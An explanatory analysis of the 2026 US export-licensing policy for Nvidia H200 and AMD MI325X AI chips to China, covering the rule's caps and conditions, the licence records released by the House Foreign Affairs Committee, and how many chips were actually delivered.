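BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments to China from a third country, transfers of chips within China, and sales to Russia, Iran and other arms-embargoed countries. The presumption also still applied to sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Nvidia could therefore seek case-by-case review for H200s going to an Alibaba data centre in China, but not for H200s going to one in Malaysia.

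The restriction on overseas data centres had a drawback, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank. CFR's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* points out that the restriction stopped Chinese cloud companies from using these chips to compete abroad, but also ensured that they would use every licensed chip inside China, for AI training and other sensitive work.

The new policy excluded shipments from third countries, so BIS would have presumed denial of a licence to send Nvidia's H200s straight from Taiwan to China. To benefit from the policy, Nvidia had to bring the chips into the United States first, where a new tariff applied.

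### Two technical limits

A chip qualified only if its TPP was below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory, and it often determines how fast the chip can run a large model.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes |
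| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |

BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. It evidently chose the TPP limit with the MI325X in mind, since that chip falls only about 80 points below it. CFR described the two limits as alternatives, but BIS joined them with "and", so a chip must meet both. Nvidia could have fitted a Blackwell processor with slower memory to get below the bandwidth limit of 6,500, but the chip would still have failed on TPP.

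In its summary of the rule, BIS also limited the new policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. BIS did not repeat this condition in the amended regulations, so it was less clear whether the policy covered a weaker chip launched later.

### Supply for American customers

An applicant had to tell BIS how many units of the chip had gone to commercial customers for use in the United States. It also had to give the chip's specifications and explain any changes since launch.

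The applicant then promised not to fill Chinese orders if this would delay any existing or new US order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It also promised that production for China would not take foundry capacity away from similar or more advanced chips for use in the United States. Foundries, such as those of Nvidia's supplier TSMC, are factories that make chips designed by other companies.

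These promises covered much more than AI chips, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). The first included Nvidia's gaming processors, and the second included smartphone chips designed by other companies. Read literally, the promises could have blocked a sale of H200s to China because gaming cards reached an American shop late.

IFP distinguished between H200s that Nvidia already had and those it would still have to make. It found only weak public evidence that selling the existing stock to China would deprive American customers of chips. Combined worldwide sales of the H100 and H200 had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the fourth quarter of 2025, and Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s left. But Chinese buyers were reportedly paying about $27,000 for an H200 that cost $30,000–34,000 on US online markets, and some American customers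 might have wanted it at the lower price. Large US buyers may already have been paying less than that, so BIS would have needed private sales data to settle the question.

The evidence on new production was much stronger. TSMC's chief executive had said that demand for its most advanced production lines was about three times their capacity, and the main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory had sold out for 2026. In early March, Nvidia reportedly stopped making H200s while it waited for Chinese import approvals, and moved the capacity to its newer Rubin chips. By IFP's maximum estimate, each new H200 would displace three-quarters of a B200, so American customers would lose 27,000 TPP for every 15,832 that China gained.

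Strict enforcement of the supply promises could therefore have limited Nvidia to selling the H200s it already had. CFR went further and concluded that faithful enforcement would block most or all exports, which is hard to reconcile with the weak evidence on existing stock. An exporter could also have argued that the second promise covered only foundries, not the separate companies that make memory. But the first promise would still have applied if a memory shortage delayed the exporter's American orders.

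### How the cap works

The applicant had to show that total exports of the chip to China and Macau would be no more than half of the total shipped to customers for use in the United States. If 1,000,000 units had gone to US end users, the limit was:

1,000,000 × 50% = 500,000 chips

This limit covered all buyers in China and Macau together. If they bought the full 500,000 chips, they would have a third of the 1.5 million sold in the two markets.

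BIS measured both totals in TPP. For a single model, this gives the same result as counting chips, because every unit has the same TPP. A million H200s total about 15.8 billion TPP, so China could receive up to 7.9 billion.

The US total was cumulative from the chip's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the licence application, so China did not get a new allowance each year. The limit would not fall when American owners retired their chips, because BIS counted shipments rather than chips in use.

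BIS was less clear about when to start counting exports to China. The start date hardly matters for the H200, which Nvidia could not previously sell there without a licence. It matters more for the A100, which Nvidia sold freely in China until August 2022. If those sales counted, they would have used up at least part of the A100's allowance.

The cap could grow with American sales. Another 100,000 units shipped in the United States would raise it by 50,000, but a seller would have to file a new application to use the increase. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that the cap would initially rise by about 150,000 chips a quarter. This looks far too high. Even if all 23,000 H100s and H200s sold worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 had been H200s, and 85% of them had gone to the United States, the cap would have risen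 by fewer than 10,000.

Each product had its own cap. BIS defined a product by its TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power consumption, so the H100 and H200 counted separately despite having the same TPP. BIS gave no specific reason for separate caps, but they prevented Nvidia from using its large American sales of Blackwell chips to justify selling more H200s to China. They also discouraged companies from designing chips only for China, as Nvidia had done with the A800 and H800, because a chip with no American sales would have a cap of zero.

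The wording left open whether BIS could grant licences that together exceeded the cap. Suppose the cap is 500,000 chips and Nvidia, having exported none, holds a licence for 300,000 and applies to sell another 300,000. The two orders together exceed the cap by 100,000. BIS wrote that total shipments "will be" no more than 50%, so Nvidia could not ship both orders in full without breaking its certification. But the rule did not expressly stop BIS from granting both licences, so licensed quantities could add up to more than the cap even if shipments stayed below it.

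BIS set no limit for each buyer, so one company could in principle have bought the whole allowance. In March, officials discussed letting each Chinese company buy up to 75,000 H200s, with AMD's MI325 chips counting towards the same limit, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance had each reportedly told Nvidia they wanted twice that number (PC Gamer, *In yet another twist in the US China chip export fiasco*). The proposed limit counted chips, not TPP, so a company that filled its limit with MI325Xs would have received about 32% more computing power than one that filled it with H200s.

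The 50% cap was also weaker than a legal prohibition. If an applicant did not make the required certifications, BIS would review its application under a presumption of denial, but could still approve it. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly described the rule as a statement of current policy, because the administration could change it or approve exports above the cap.

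### Who may use the chips

The applicant had to confirm that the chips were not for military, military-intelligence or weapons uses, and that no company on the Entity List was involved in the sale. Military users and listed companies could not have remote access to the chips either. This condition was necessary because a customer can rent an H200 over the internet without having the chip on its premises.

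The applicant also had to provide:

- a description of how the buyer screened its own customers
- a description of the buyer's physical security
- a list of intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or with parent companies there

If the buyer rented out computing power, the applicant also had to verify the buyer's promises not to transfer the parameters of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission, and not to give prohibited users remote access to algorithms trained on the chips.

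Most of this information had to come from the Chinese buyer. CNAS considered it unrealistic to expect a company such as Alibaba to screen out customers against the Chinese government's wishes. Buyers can also act as fronts. CNAS cites research finding that Huawei probably used another company, Sophgo, to obtain nearly three million TSMC-made chips.

CFR cited Tencent, which the Defense Department had identified as a "Chinese Military Company". That label alone does not make a company a "military end user" under the EAR, which define the term separately. An exporter could therefore have truthfully made the certification for a company that the Defense Department associated with China's military.

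IAPS argued that BIS would have almost no leverage after delivery. The threat of refusing future licences might not deter a buyer that had received hundreds of thousands of chips in one transaction. This criticism applies particularly to large licences, because a buyer approved for smaller quantities at a time would have more to lose by breaking the conditions.

BIS could also add conditions to individual licences. In July 2026, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said Chinese buyers had to accept inspections as a condition of purchase, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank (FDD 2026). He did not say whether any inspections had taken place.

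### Checking the certifications

BIS wrote that it would "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by any method it thought appropriate. It could, for example, ask TSMC or a memory supplier whether orders for China were displacing other production. IFP published a list of questions BIS could ask, including what each supplier would make with the capacity if BIS refused the export.

BIS could count exports to China from the electronic export filings, but it would find American end use harder to establish. Nvidia knows who bought its chips, but a server manufacturer might take delivery in Texas and sell the finished machines abroad, in which case the chips should not count towards the US total. Neither Nvidia nor AMD publishes US sales for each model, so outsiders could not calculate the cap exactly.

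BIS also had few people to do the checking. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that BIS's enforcement unit had 299 positions and that 25 enforcement officials were stationed overseas. He said they had more cases and leads than they could handle. He had reason to stress the shortage because he was asking for a larger budget, but 25 officials would struggle to monitor hundreds of thousands of chips in China alongside BIS's other work around the world.

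An applicant could qualify for case-by-case review by promising to submit the certification before export. BIS could therefore approve a quantity before seeing the evidence that it was within the cap.

The rule set no special penalty for a false certification, so the general penalties applied. Besides losing its licence retroactively, an applicant could face civil fines under ECRA of up to twice the value of a transaction. For a sale of 10,000 H200s at $27,000 each, the maximum fine would be $540 million.

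Suppose a seller reported 1,000,000 units shipped for US use when the true number was 900,000. The correct cap would be 450,000. If the seller had already sent 500,000 to China, BIS could punish it and stop further sales, but the extra 50,000 chips would remain with their Chinese buyers.

False claims about supply would be harder to prove, because they involve predictions. A US order might be late for many reasons, and CFR thought the Commerce Department would find it difficult or impossible to show that an exporter had knowingly certified something false. The exporter still took some legal risk, particularly if its own records contradicted what it told BIS.

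### Testing and the 25 per cent tariff

An independent laboratory in the United States had to review every shipment before export. It could test a sample of its choosing from each batch to confirm that the chips were no more powerful than the application stated. The laboratory had to be headquartered in the United States and could not own a stake in any company involved in the sale.

BIS could disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters using that laboratory would then lose access to case-by-case review until they told BIS they had chosen another qualified laboratory. This gave BIS a way to delay sales without revoking a licence.

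The testing requirement also exposed the chips to a US import tariff. On 14 January, President Trump imposed a 25% duty on chips in two narrow ranges of performance. He did so under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows the president to restrict imports that threaten national security. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out the duty.

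| TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 | H200 |
| 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 | MI325X |

Trump exempted chips for large data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, public agencies and several other uses in the United States. The tariff therefore fell mainly on chips that were only passing through the country, as White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains. But the data-centre exemption covered only facilities needing more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, so a smaller American site might also have had to pay unless it qualified for another exemption.

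The duty on an H200 imported at a value of $27,000 was:

$27,000 × 25% = $6,750

Trump ruled out drawback, the refund of duty that US customs law often allows when an importer re-exports goods. BIS also required the tests to take place in the "customs territory" of the United States, which excludes foreign trade zones, where companies can store and process goods before paying duty. Exporters therefore could not test the chips in such a zone and send them on to China duty-free.

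The government had said it expected a 15% share of revenue from licensed H20 sales, but had published no regulation requiring it. The tariff gave it a firmer legal basis for collecting money on H200s, and CNAS suggested that routing the chips through an American laboratory might be a way to avoid the constitutional ban on export taxes. A challenger could argue that a non-refundable duty on chips destined for China is in practice an export tax. The government could reply that the duty falls on imports and can also apply to chips that stay in the country. IAPS thought that Nvidia and AMD were unlikely to sue, because they benefited from the arrangement.

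IAPS estimated that the tariff could raise at most about $6.75 billion, assuming sales of a million H200s at $27,000 each. It considered this trivial compared with annual federal tax revenue of about $5.2 trillion.

### How many chips the cap would admit

Published estimates of the H200 cap ranged from 787,500 to about a million chips.

| Source | Assumed H200 sales outside China | Assumed US share | Cap on H200s | Equivalent TPP |
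|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | about 2.1 million | 75% | about 787,500 | 12.5 billion |
| CNAS | 2 million | 85% | about 850,000 | 13.5 billion |
| CFR | about 2 million | all | about 1 million | 15.8 billion |

IFP and CNAS both started from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2025, and assumed that roughly half were H200s. They differed mainly on the US share. IFP used the approximate US share of the world's computing power, including China's. CNAS excluded China, which is more appropriate for a chip that Nvidia could not lawfully sell there without a licence. CFR's figure is probably too high because CFR treated all the sales as American.

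The split between H100s and H200s is the larger uncertainty. The CNAS method would give a cap of about 730,000 if H200s made up 40% of the 4.3 million instead of half, and about 1.1 million if they made up 60%.

AMD's MI325X added little to the total because AMD had sold far fewer chips. IFP estimated that the cap would allow about 29,600 MI325Xs, for a combined total of 817,000 chips, and thought the true total was unlikely to exceed a million. CNAS estimated that the combined limit was equivalent in computing power to about 890,000 H200s. IAPS's figure of 900,000 comes from the CNAS analysis, so it is not independent support. BIS later approved more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested for China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

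These estimates assumed that BIS would approve only the two chips covered by the tariff. CNAS estimated that China could receive the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if BIS also licensed the H100 and every other eligible chip up to its cap.

A cap of 850,000 H200s allowed 17 times as much computing power as the 790 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule had offered each middle-group country. CNAS estimated that Chinese factories would make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, so the cap would let in more than twice as much computing power as China produced. IFP put the ratio at about four to one for a million chips, mainly because it assumed lower Chinese output. CNAS warned that China could produce significantly more if it overcame its shortage of high-bandwidth memory.

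The 50% formula would allow China to buy far more computing power if the administration extended it to newer chips. CFR calculated that applying it to the GB300 could allow sales of 2.5 million of those chips to China in 2027. Those sales would increase the computing power China installed that year by more than 1,000%, compared with using only Chinese chips.

### The administration's defence

Kessler argued that export controls should change as technology advances. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), he said the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

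Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, answered critics at a House hearing on 14 January. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reports that he said "We're not opening the floodgates" and stressed that China would not get Blackwell or Rubin chips. He called the H200 "suboptimal" and cited the 50% cap and the restriction on overseas data centres.

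The cap allowed fewer sales than an unrestricted policy would have. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, over twice what the cap would allow by most estimates. But in his answer, Kratsios did not address the objection that even the capped amount could provide more AI computing power than China produces in a year.

At another hearing the same day, former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger warned that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation. When Democratic congressman Bill Foster asked about uses such as nuclear weapons design, Kratsios replied that China already had chips that could do such work. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that H200s would make military computing possible for the first time, but a weaker one to the concern about volume, since several hundred thousand more chips would let China do more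 of this work or do it faster.

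## December 2025 to October 2026: chips approved and chips shipped

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 21 applications to sell a total of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, but neither Nvidia nor AMD had shipped any of them. Nvidia began deliveries in the summer. By late October it had probably sold around 90,000 H200s in China, roughly a sixth of the number its licences allowed, mainly because the Chinese government was letting in only small batches.

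### How the licence records became public

Licence applications are normally confidential, but ECRA requires BIS to give the information to a congressional committee responsible for export controls if the committee's chairman or the senior member of the minority party asks. The committee may publish confidential material only if the full committee determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national interest.

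The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on 19 November 2026 to release records of Nvidia and AMD chips approved for China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The committee credited the release to its chairman, Brian Mast, and called it the most detailed disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). Its earlier figures for Huawei had mostly been totals, whereas these records listed buyers, sellers and quantities.

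Until then, even members of Congress had trouble getting basic numbers. Senator Chris Coons asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in a letter on 5 May how many H200s BIS had licensed and how many had reached China by the end of April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026). BIS completed its summary of the licences six days later, but the public did not see it for another six months.

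### Requests and approvals

Companies applied to sell 3,444,160 chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated news report based on the committee's documents. BIS approved about a quarter of that number:

879,868 ÷ 3,444,160 ≈ 25.5%

Nvidia received licences for 579,868 H200s and AMD for 300,000 MI325Xs. The MI325X has a higher TPP, so AMD had 34% of the licensed chips but 41% of the licensed computing power. The licensed chips totalled about 15.5 billion TPP, equivalent to 976,000 H200s.

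| Buyer | Chips approved | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent, a social media and games company, and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | Nvidia 75,000; AMD 75,000 |
| ByteDance, the company behind TikTok | 150,000 | Nvidia 75,000; AMD 75,000 |
| Alibaba, an online retail and cloud company | 75,000 | Probably Nvidia |
| Baidu, a search company | 43,000 | Not reported |
| BYD, a carmaker | 4,000 | Not reported |
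| All other buyers | 457,868 | Nvidia and AMD |
| Total | 879,868 | Nvidia 579,868; AMD 300,000 |

BIS did not necessarily refuse the other 2.56 million chips. It approved some applications for a smaller quantity than the seller wanted, and may have returned others or still been considering them in May. The total is also a poor measure of how many chips China would have bought, because a company unsure which licence would come through had a reason to place conditional orders with both Nvidia and AMD.

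Hawkins and King report in *US considers capping Nvidia H200 chips at 75,000 per Chinese customer* that most of the early requests for H200s were for use outside China. Alibaba, for example, wanted to put some in Malaysia. The January rule left such sales under a presumption of denial. If the 3.4 million chips include those meant for overseas data centres, part of the gap between requests and approvals reflects where buyers wanted to use the chips, not how many they wanted.

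### A ceiling of 75,000 per buyer

On 19 December 2025, eleven days after President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales, Nvidia applied to sell 445,000 of the chips to Tencent. BIS approved 75,000. Nine of the 21 licences were for exactly that number, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. BIS almost certainly applied a standard ceiling, though it never published one.

By mid-May the licensing terms included the limit officials had discussed in March, according to two people cited in *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026), a Reuters report published by Aaj TV. Buyers could order from Nvidia or through a few approved distributors, including Lenovo and Foxconn. Lenovo said it was one of several companies approved to sell the H200 in China as part of Nvidia's licence.

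Hawkins and King reported that some officials considered volume the most important restriction. Officials had already set an overall limit of a million chips for China, more than many of them wanted but far fewer than Nvidia had first proposed. A million H200s in one place would make one of the world's largest supercomputers, whereas 75,000 would fill a medium-sized data centre of about 100 megawatts. The ceiling of 75,000 for each buyer therefore made it harder for any one company to assemble a very large cluster, even if China received hundreds of thousands of chips. By May, BIS had licensed 88% of the million, leaving room for only one more licence of 75,000.

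In March, officials had talked about counting AMD's chips towards the same 75,000-chip ceiling as Nvidia's, but the licences allowed Tencent and ByteDance each to buy 75,000 chips from Nvidia and another 75,000 from AMD. BIS seems to have applied the ceiling to each chip model separately. Tencent's two licences together cover about 2.8 billion TPP, equivalent to 174,000 H200s and more than the 2.1 billion TPP that the Commerce Department authorised for G42 in the United Arab Emirates.

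In August the Financial Times reported that the United States had cleared Chinese companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, more than the earlier figure of 75,000. Several articles repeated the higher figure, including The Asia Business Daily's *China Allows Import of Nvidia H200 Chips to Mainland* and James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* (2026) gave both figures without reconciling them. The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* pointed out that nobody had documented a change from 75,000.

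The 75,000 figure is much better supported for licences issued by 11 May, because the records match what Bloomberg and Reuters had reported independently of them. BIS could have raised the ceiling after the period covered by the published records. The Financial Times' sources may also have been converting between chips, since 75,000 MI325Xs have the same TPP as about 99,000 H200s, but no direct evidence supports this. The discrepancy did not affect deliveries as of August, because the largest known buyers had received only about 10,000 H200s each.

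### AMD's licences and the 50 per cent cap

The January rule capped exports of each chip to China at half the number shipped to users in the United States. Readers can check both sellers' licences against the estimates of US sales that IFP and CNAS published early in the year.

| Chip | Licensed for China | US shipments needed to use the licences in full | Estimated US shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
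| Nvidia H200 | 579,868 | about 1.16 million | 1.6–1.7 million |
| AMD MI325X | 300,000 | 600,000 | about 59,000 |

Nvidia's licences amounted to between 68% and 74% of the estimated cap on the H200, so the cap probably did not stop Nvidia from shipping everything BIS had approved.

BIS licensed 300,000 of AMD's MI325Xs, far more than the cap appears to allow. IFP's estimate would allow about 29,600, and the CNAS estimates imply a similar figure. Neither think tank had AMD's sales data, but both would have to be wrong by a factor of ten for AMD to ship all 300,000 within the cap.

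The other explanation is that BIS licensed more chips than the cap allowed. The cap was only a condition for favourable review, so BIS could legally approve more. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that applicants had to report their total US shipments when they applied. BIS should therefore have known how AMD's request compared with its American sales.

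If the estimates are right and BIS held AMD to the cap, China could have received at most about 610,000 chips under the approved licences, not 880,000.

### How BIS vetted the sales

BIS clearly restricted the number of chips. The evidence that it looked closely at the buyers is weaker.

In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff in recent months to approve H200 sales faster. Two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to a summary in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). Days earlier, *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (Robbins, Schmitz and Larson, 2026) had reported that the department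 cleared Chinese companies to handle Nvidia chips despite concerns among cabinet officials and intelligence agencies.

These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources. BIS had approved the 21 known applications by 11 May, so the reported pressure "in recent months" may have concerned later ones. BIS was also slow to decide at least some of the early applications, as hardly any H200s had licences by early March, about two and a half months after Nvidia's application for Tencent. BIS may still have met the 90-day limit in Part 750, which excludes time spent negotiating conditions.

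Overruling another department is not in itself improper, and the overruled department can appeal, ultimately to the President. None of the reports mentions such an appeal. Senior officials may have thought the objections too minor to pursue, or seen little point in appealing to a president who had announced the sales himself.

The committee found that every application from Nvidia and AMD gave a "low" rating for the risk of diversion, meaning that chips end up with someone other than the approved user. Because the rating was always the same, it could not help officials tell safer buyers from riskier ones, and some of the applications gave reason for caution.

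Several of Nvidia's applications named Maginfra, New Matrix Information Technologies and Aivres Systems as parties to the sales. The committee said public reports had raised questions about diversion risks posed by all three. Mast called Maginfra and New Matrix "fake companies". According to Inquisitr, the New York Times had reported earlier in November that both had empty offices and connections to companies under national security sanctions. Neither company answered CNBC's requests for comment.

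A company named on an application may not have received any chips, and BIS may not have accepted its role. Mast said only that it would be a serious concern "if BIS approved the sale of these chips to these firms". But BIS can check a company's premises before it decides on an application, and an empty office is one of the easier warning signs to find.

A further objection concerned the buyers themselves. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were all on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies when the committee released the records. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that such companies had received over 30% of the AI chips sent to China, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. His percentage matches the approvals, not the deliveries:

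(150,000 + 75,000 + 43,000 + 4,000) ÷ 879,868 ≈ 31%

The Defense Department added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to the list in June 2026, after BIS had approved their licences. Tencent, whose licences made up 17% of the total, was the only one of the four already listed when BIS decided. The timing weakens the criticism only slightly, because Bloomberg had reported in March that Washington had designated or planned to designate three of China's four biggest technology companies. Officials who consulted the Defense Department would have known about the planned designations. Being listed is a reason to examine a sale carefully, although it does not bar a company from receiving chips under the EAR.

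The Commerce Department replied that its January rule had imposed "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. A BIS spokesperson told CNBC that several agencies took part in the decisions and that Congress had received information about denials as well as approvals. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, thought BIS had approved the licences "with little scrutiny".

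Nvidia said that the review and licensing process had taken more than six months and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. That is longer than the five months between Trump's announcement and the BIS summary, so Nvidia was presumably counting later steps too. BIS did limit volumes, cutting the Tencent order by 83%. But a smaller order can still go to the wrong user, and neither BIS nor Nvidia has published the checks officials made on each buyer.

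### From approval to delivery

In January 2026 Chinese customs blocked H200s from entering the country. About two weeks later, the Chinese government allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 of the chips between them, as Reuters reported in TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026). The approval was conditional, but purchases of that size would have used up most of Nvidia's stock.

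Nvidia could not take advantage of it because BIS had only just published its rule. On 24 February, David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By early March, BIS had authorised only a small number of H200s.

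By the time BIS issued most of the licences, the Chinese government had changed its position. According to Aaj TV, Lutnick told senators in April that Beijing had not yet let companies buy H200s because it wanted their money to go to China's own chip industry. BIS marked the licences "Approved, not shipped", and Reuters confirmed on 14 May that about ten companies had permission to buy but none had received any chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined Trump's trip to Beijing that week, hoping for a breakthrough.

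Beijing was reluctant partly because it wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers. Its officials were also looking for foreign dependencies in important technology after the State Council, China's cabinet, issued two sets of rules on supply-chain security. One of Reuters' sources said changes on the American side had partly caused the shift, but did not know which changes.

The detour through the United States for testing and the tariff was one likely irritant, because it made people in Beijing worry that somebody might tamper with the chips on the way. Nvidia had also complained that the US conditions were strict enough to put off Chinese buyers. The licence terms may therefore have reduced demand, even though the licences covered a large number of chips.

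On 14 July Kessler told the House committee that shipments had started but that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong, a volume he called trivial.

The first sizeable deliveries came soon afterwards. The Financial Times reported on 19 August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s "in recent weeks" and that other companies expected similar amounts. Each purchase needed separate approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Lenovo and other partners told Chinese customers that they could order H200 servers again.

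The Chinese government wanted its leading AI developers to keep up with American rivals, but it also wanted to protect sales by Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Chinese companies increasingly used domestic chips to run finished models, but most still depended on Nvidia to train new ones. Small batches of Nvidia chips gave developers some training capacity without taking much business from the domestic chipmakers.

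The government also told companies that they could send H200s to Hong Kong and use them there. Hong Kong lies outside the mainland's customs border, and engineers on the mainland can operate computers there over the internet. But BIS has treated Hong Kong as part of China for export licensing since 2020, so a chip sent there used up part of the US licence without counting as an import into mainland China.

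This option had limited value because Hong Kong was short of data centre space and electricity. One person quoted by the Financial Times said everyone needed the chips but few could find a way to use them in the city.

### How many chips $2.4 billion bought

In August, Nvidia left all data-centre computing revenue from China out of its forecast for the quarter to 25 October, but it earned $2.4 billion that quarter from sales of the H200 and related chips in China.

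The company did not publish the number of chips. At the price of about $27,000 that Chinese buyers were reportedly paying earlier in the year, the revenue would represent:

$2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 89,000 chips

The true number depends on what Nvidia itself received for each chip. At $34,000, the top of the range IFP found in US online markets, the number would be about 71,000. If Nvidia sold to distributors such as Lenovo for as little as $20,000, the number would be 120,000. The licences BIS had issued by May covered 579,868 H200s, so Nvidia shipped between 12% and 21% of them in the quarter. On the central estimate, about 491,000 chips remained unshipped, ignoring the few Nvidia had delivered earlier and any licences BIS granted after May.

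The estimate of 89,000 chips far exceeds the 20,000 that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August. Reuters later reported that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, so nine deliveries of that size would account for the total. But many of the chips probably went to Hong Kong, where Stanciuc wrote that H200s were piling up in November while Beijing held back approvals. Nvidia normally records revenue when a customer or distributor takes control of the goods, even if the goods then sit in a warehouse, so some of the chips behind the $2.4 billion may not have been in use by the end of October.

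Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion that quarter, so the licensed chips contributed about 2%. Customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about 9.5% of the total, but that figure includes other products, so it cannot be used to estimate H200 sales. If Nvidia imported all the licensed chips into the United States after the tariff began and declared them at the price it charged, the government would have collected about $600 million.

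AMD had shipped none of its 300,000 licensed chips by 11 May. When the records came out in November, the company said only that it complied with US export laws, so any later deliveries remain unknown.

### Which limit held sales down

The tightest limit on H200 shipments (US licences, Nvidia's supply or the demand that China let in) changed during 2026.

| Date | Licensed by BIS | Nvidia's supply | Admitted by China | Shipped | Main limit |
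|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late February | A small number | 600,000–700,000 in stock | More than 400,000, conditionally | None | US licences |
| 11 May | 579,868 | Hundreds of thousands | None in practice | None | Chinese government |
| 14 July | 579,868, plus any later licences | Hundreds of thousands | Very few | "Very few" | Chinese government |
| 19 August | 579,868, plus any later licences | About 500,000 in stock | About 10,000 per company, with more allowed in Hong Kong | At least 20,000 | Chinese government |
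| 25 October | 579,868, plus any later licences | Probably about 400,000 left | Small batches, with more allowed in Hong Kong | About 89,000 in the quarter | Chinese government and lack of space in Hong Kong |

The February entry is the least certain, because China's permission came with conditions and Nvidia told investors that month it did not know whether Beijing would allow imports. Nvidia would still have needed US licences to ship to a customer with full Chinese approval.

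There is strong evidence that Beijing was the main obstacle from May onwards. Nvidia had the chips, companies had applied for far more than they received, and US officials and Reuters' sources blamed Chinese restrictions. The 75,000 ceiling was not limiting ByteDance and Tencent, the two buyers whose deliveries are known, because each had received only about 13% of the H200s it could buy from Nvidia.

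The ceiling would have limited sales if Beijing had been more willing to allow purchases. In January, Beijing had provisionally let ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy more than 400,000 H200s. Three licences of 75,000 chips each allow 225,000, so BIS would have blocked the sale of at least 175,000 chips to those companies alone.

BIS's slow start may also have had a lasting effect. If it had issued the same three licences in late January, Nvidia could have tried to deliver up to 225,000 chips while China's conditional permission was still in place. By the time the licences were ready, Beijing was no longer letting the companies buy.

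## May to December 2026: wider licence requirements and the halt in sales

Chinese companies could also get American computing power outside the H200 and MI325X licences. Some had subsidiaries abroad that could buy chips, and others rented computing power from foreign data centres. BIS issued guidance on the subsidiaries in May 2026 and a rule on rented computing power in November. On 17 November, the day after BIS announced that rule, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, even though it had US approval to sell hundreds of thousands more.

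### The guidance of 31 May

On Sunday 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department said it would enforce the licence requirement for sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even when they were operating outside the country. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* called the weekend timing unusual and described the guidance as closing a gap that the department had created a year earlier.

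That opening dated from May 2025, when the department announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster wrote that the announcement left doubt about the parts of the rule that codified or reinforced earlier BIS guidance. A seller could have argued that sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia no longer needed a licence, because BIS had abandoned the rule that required one.

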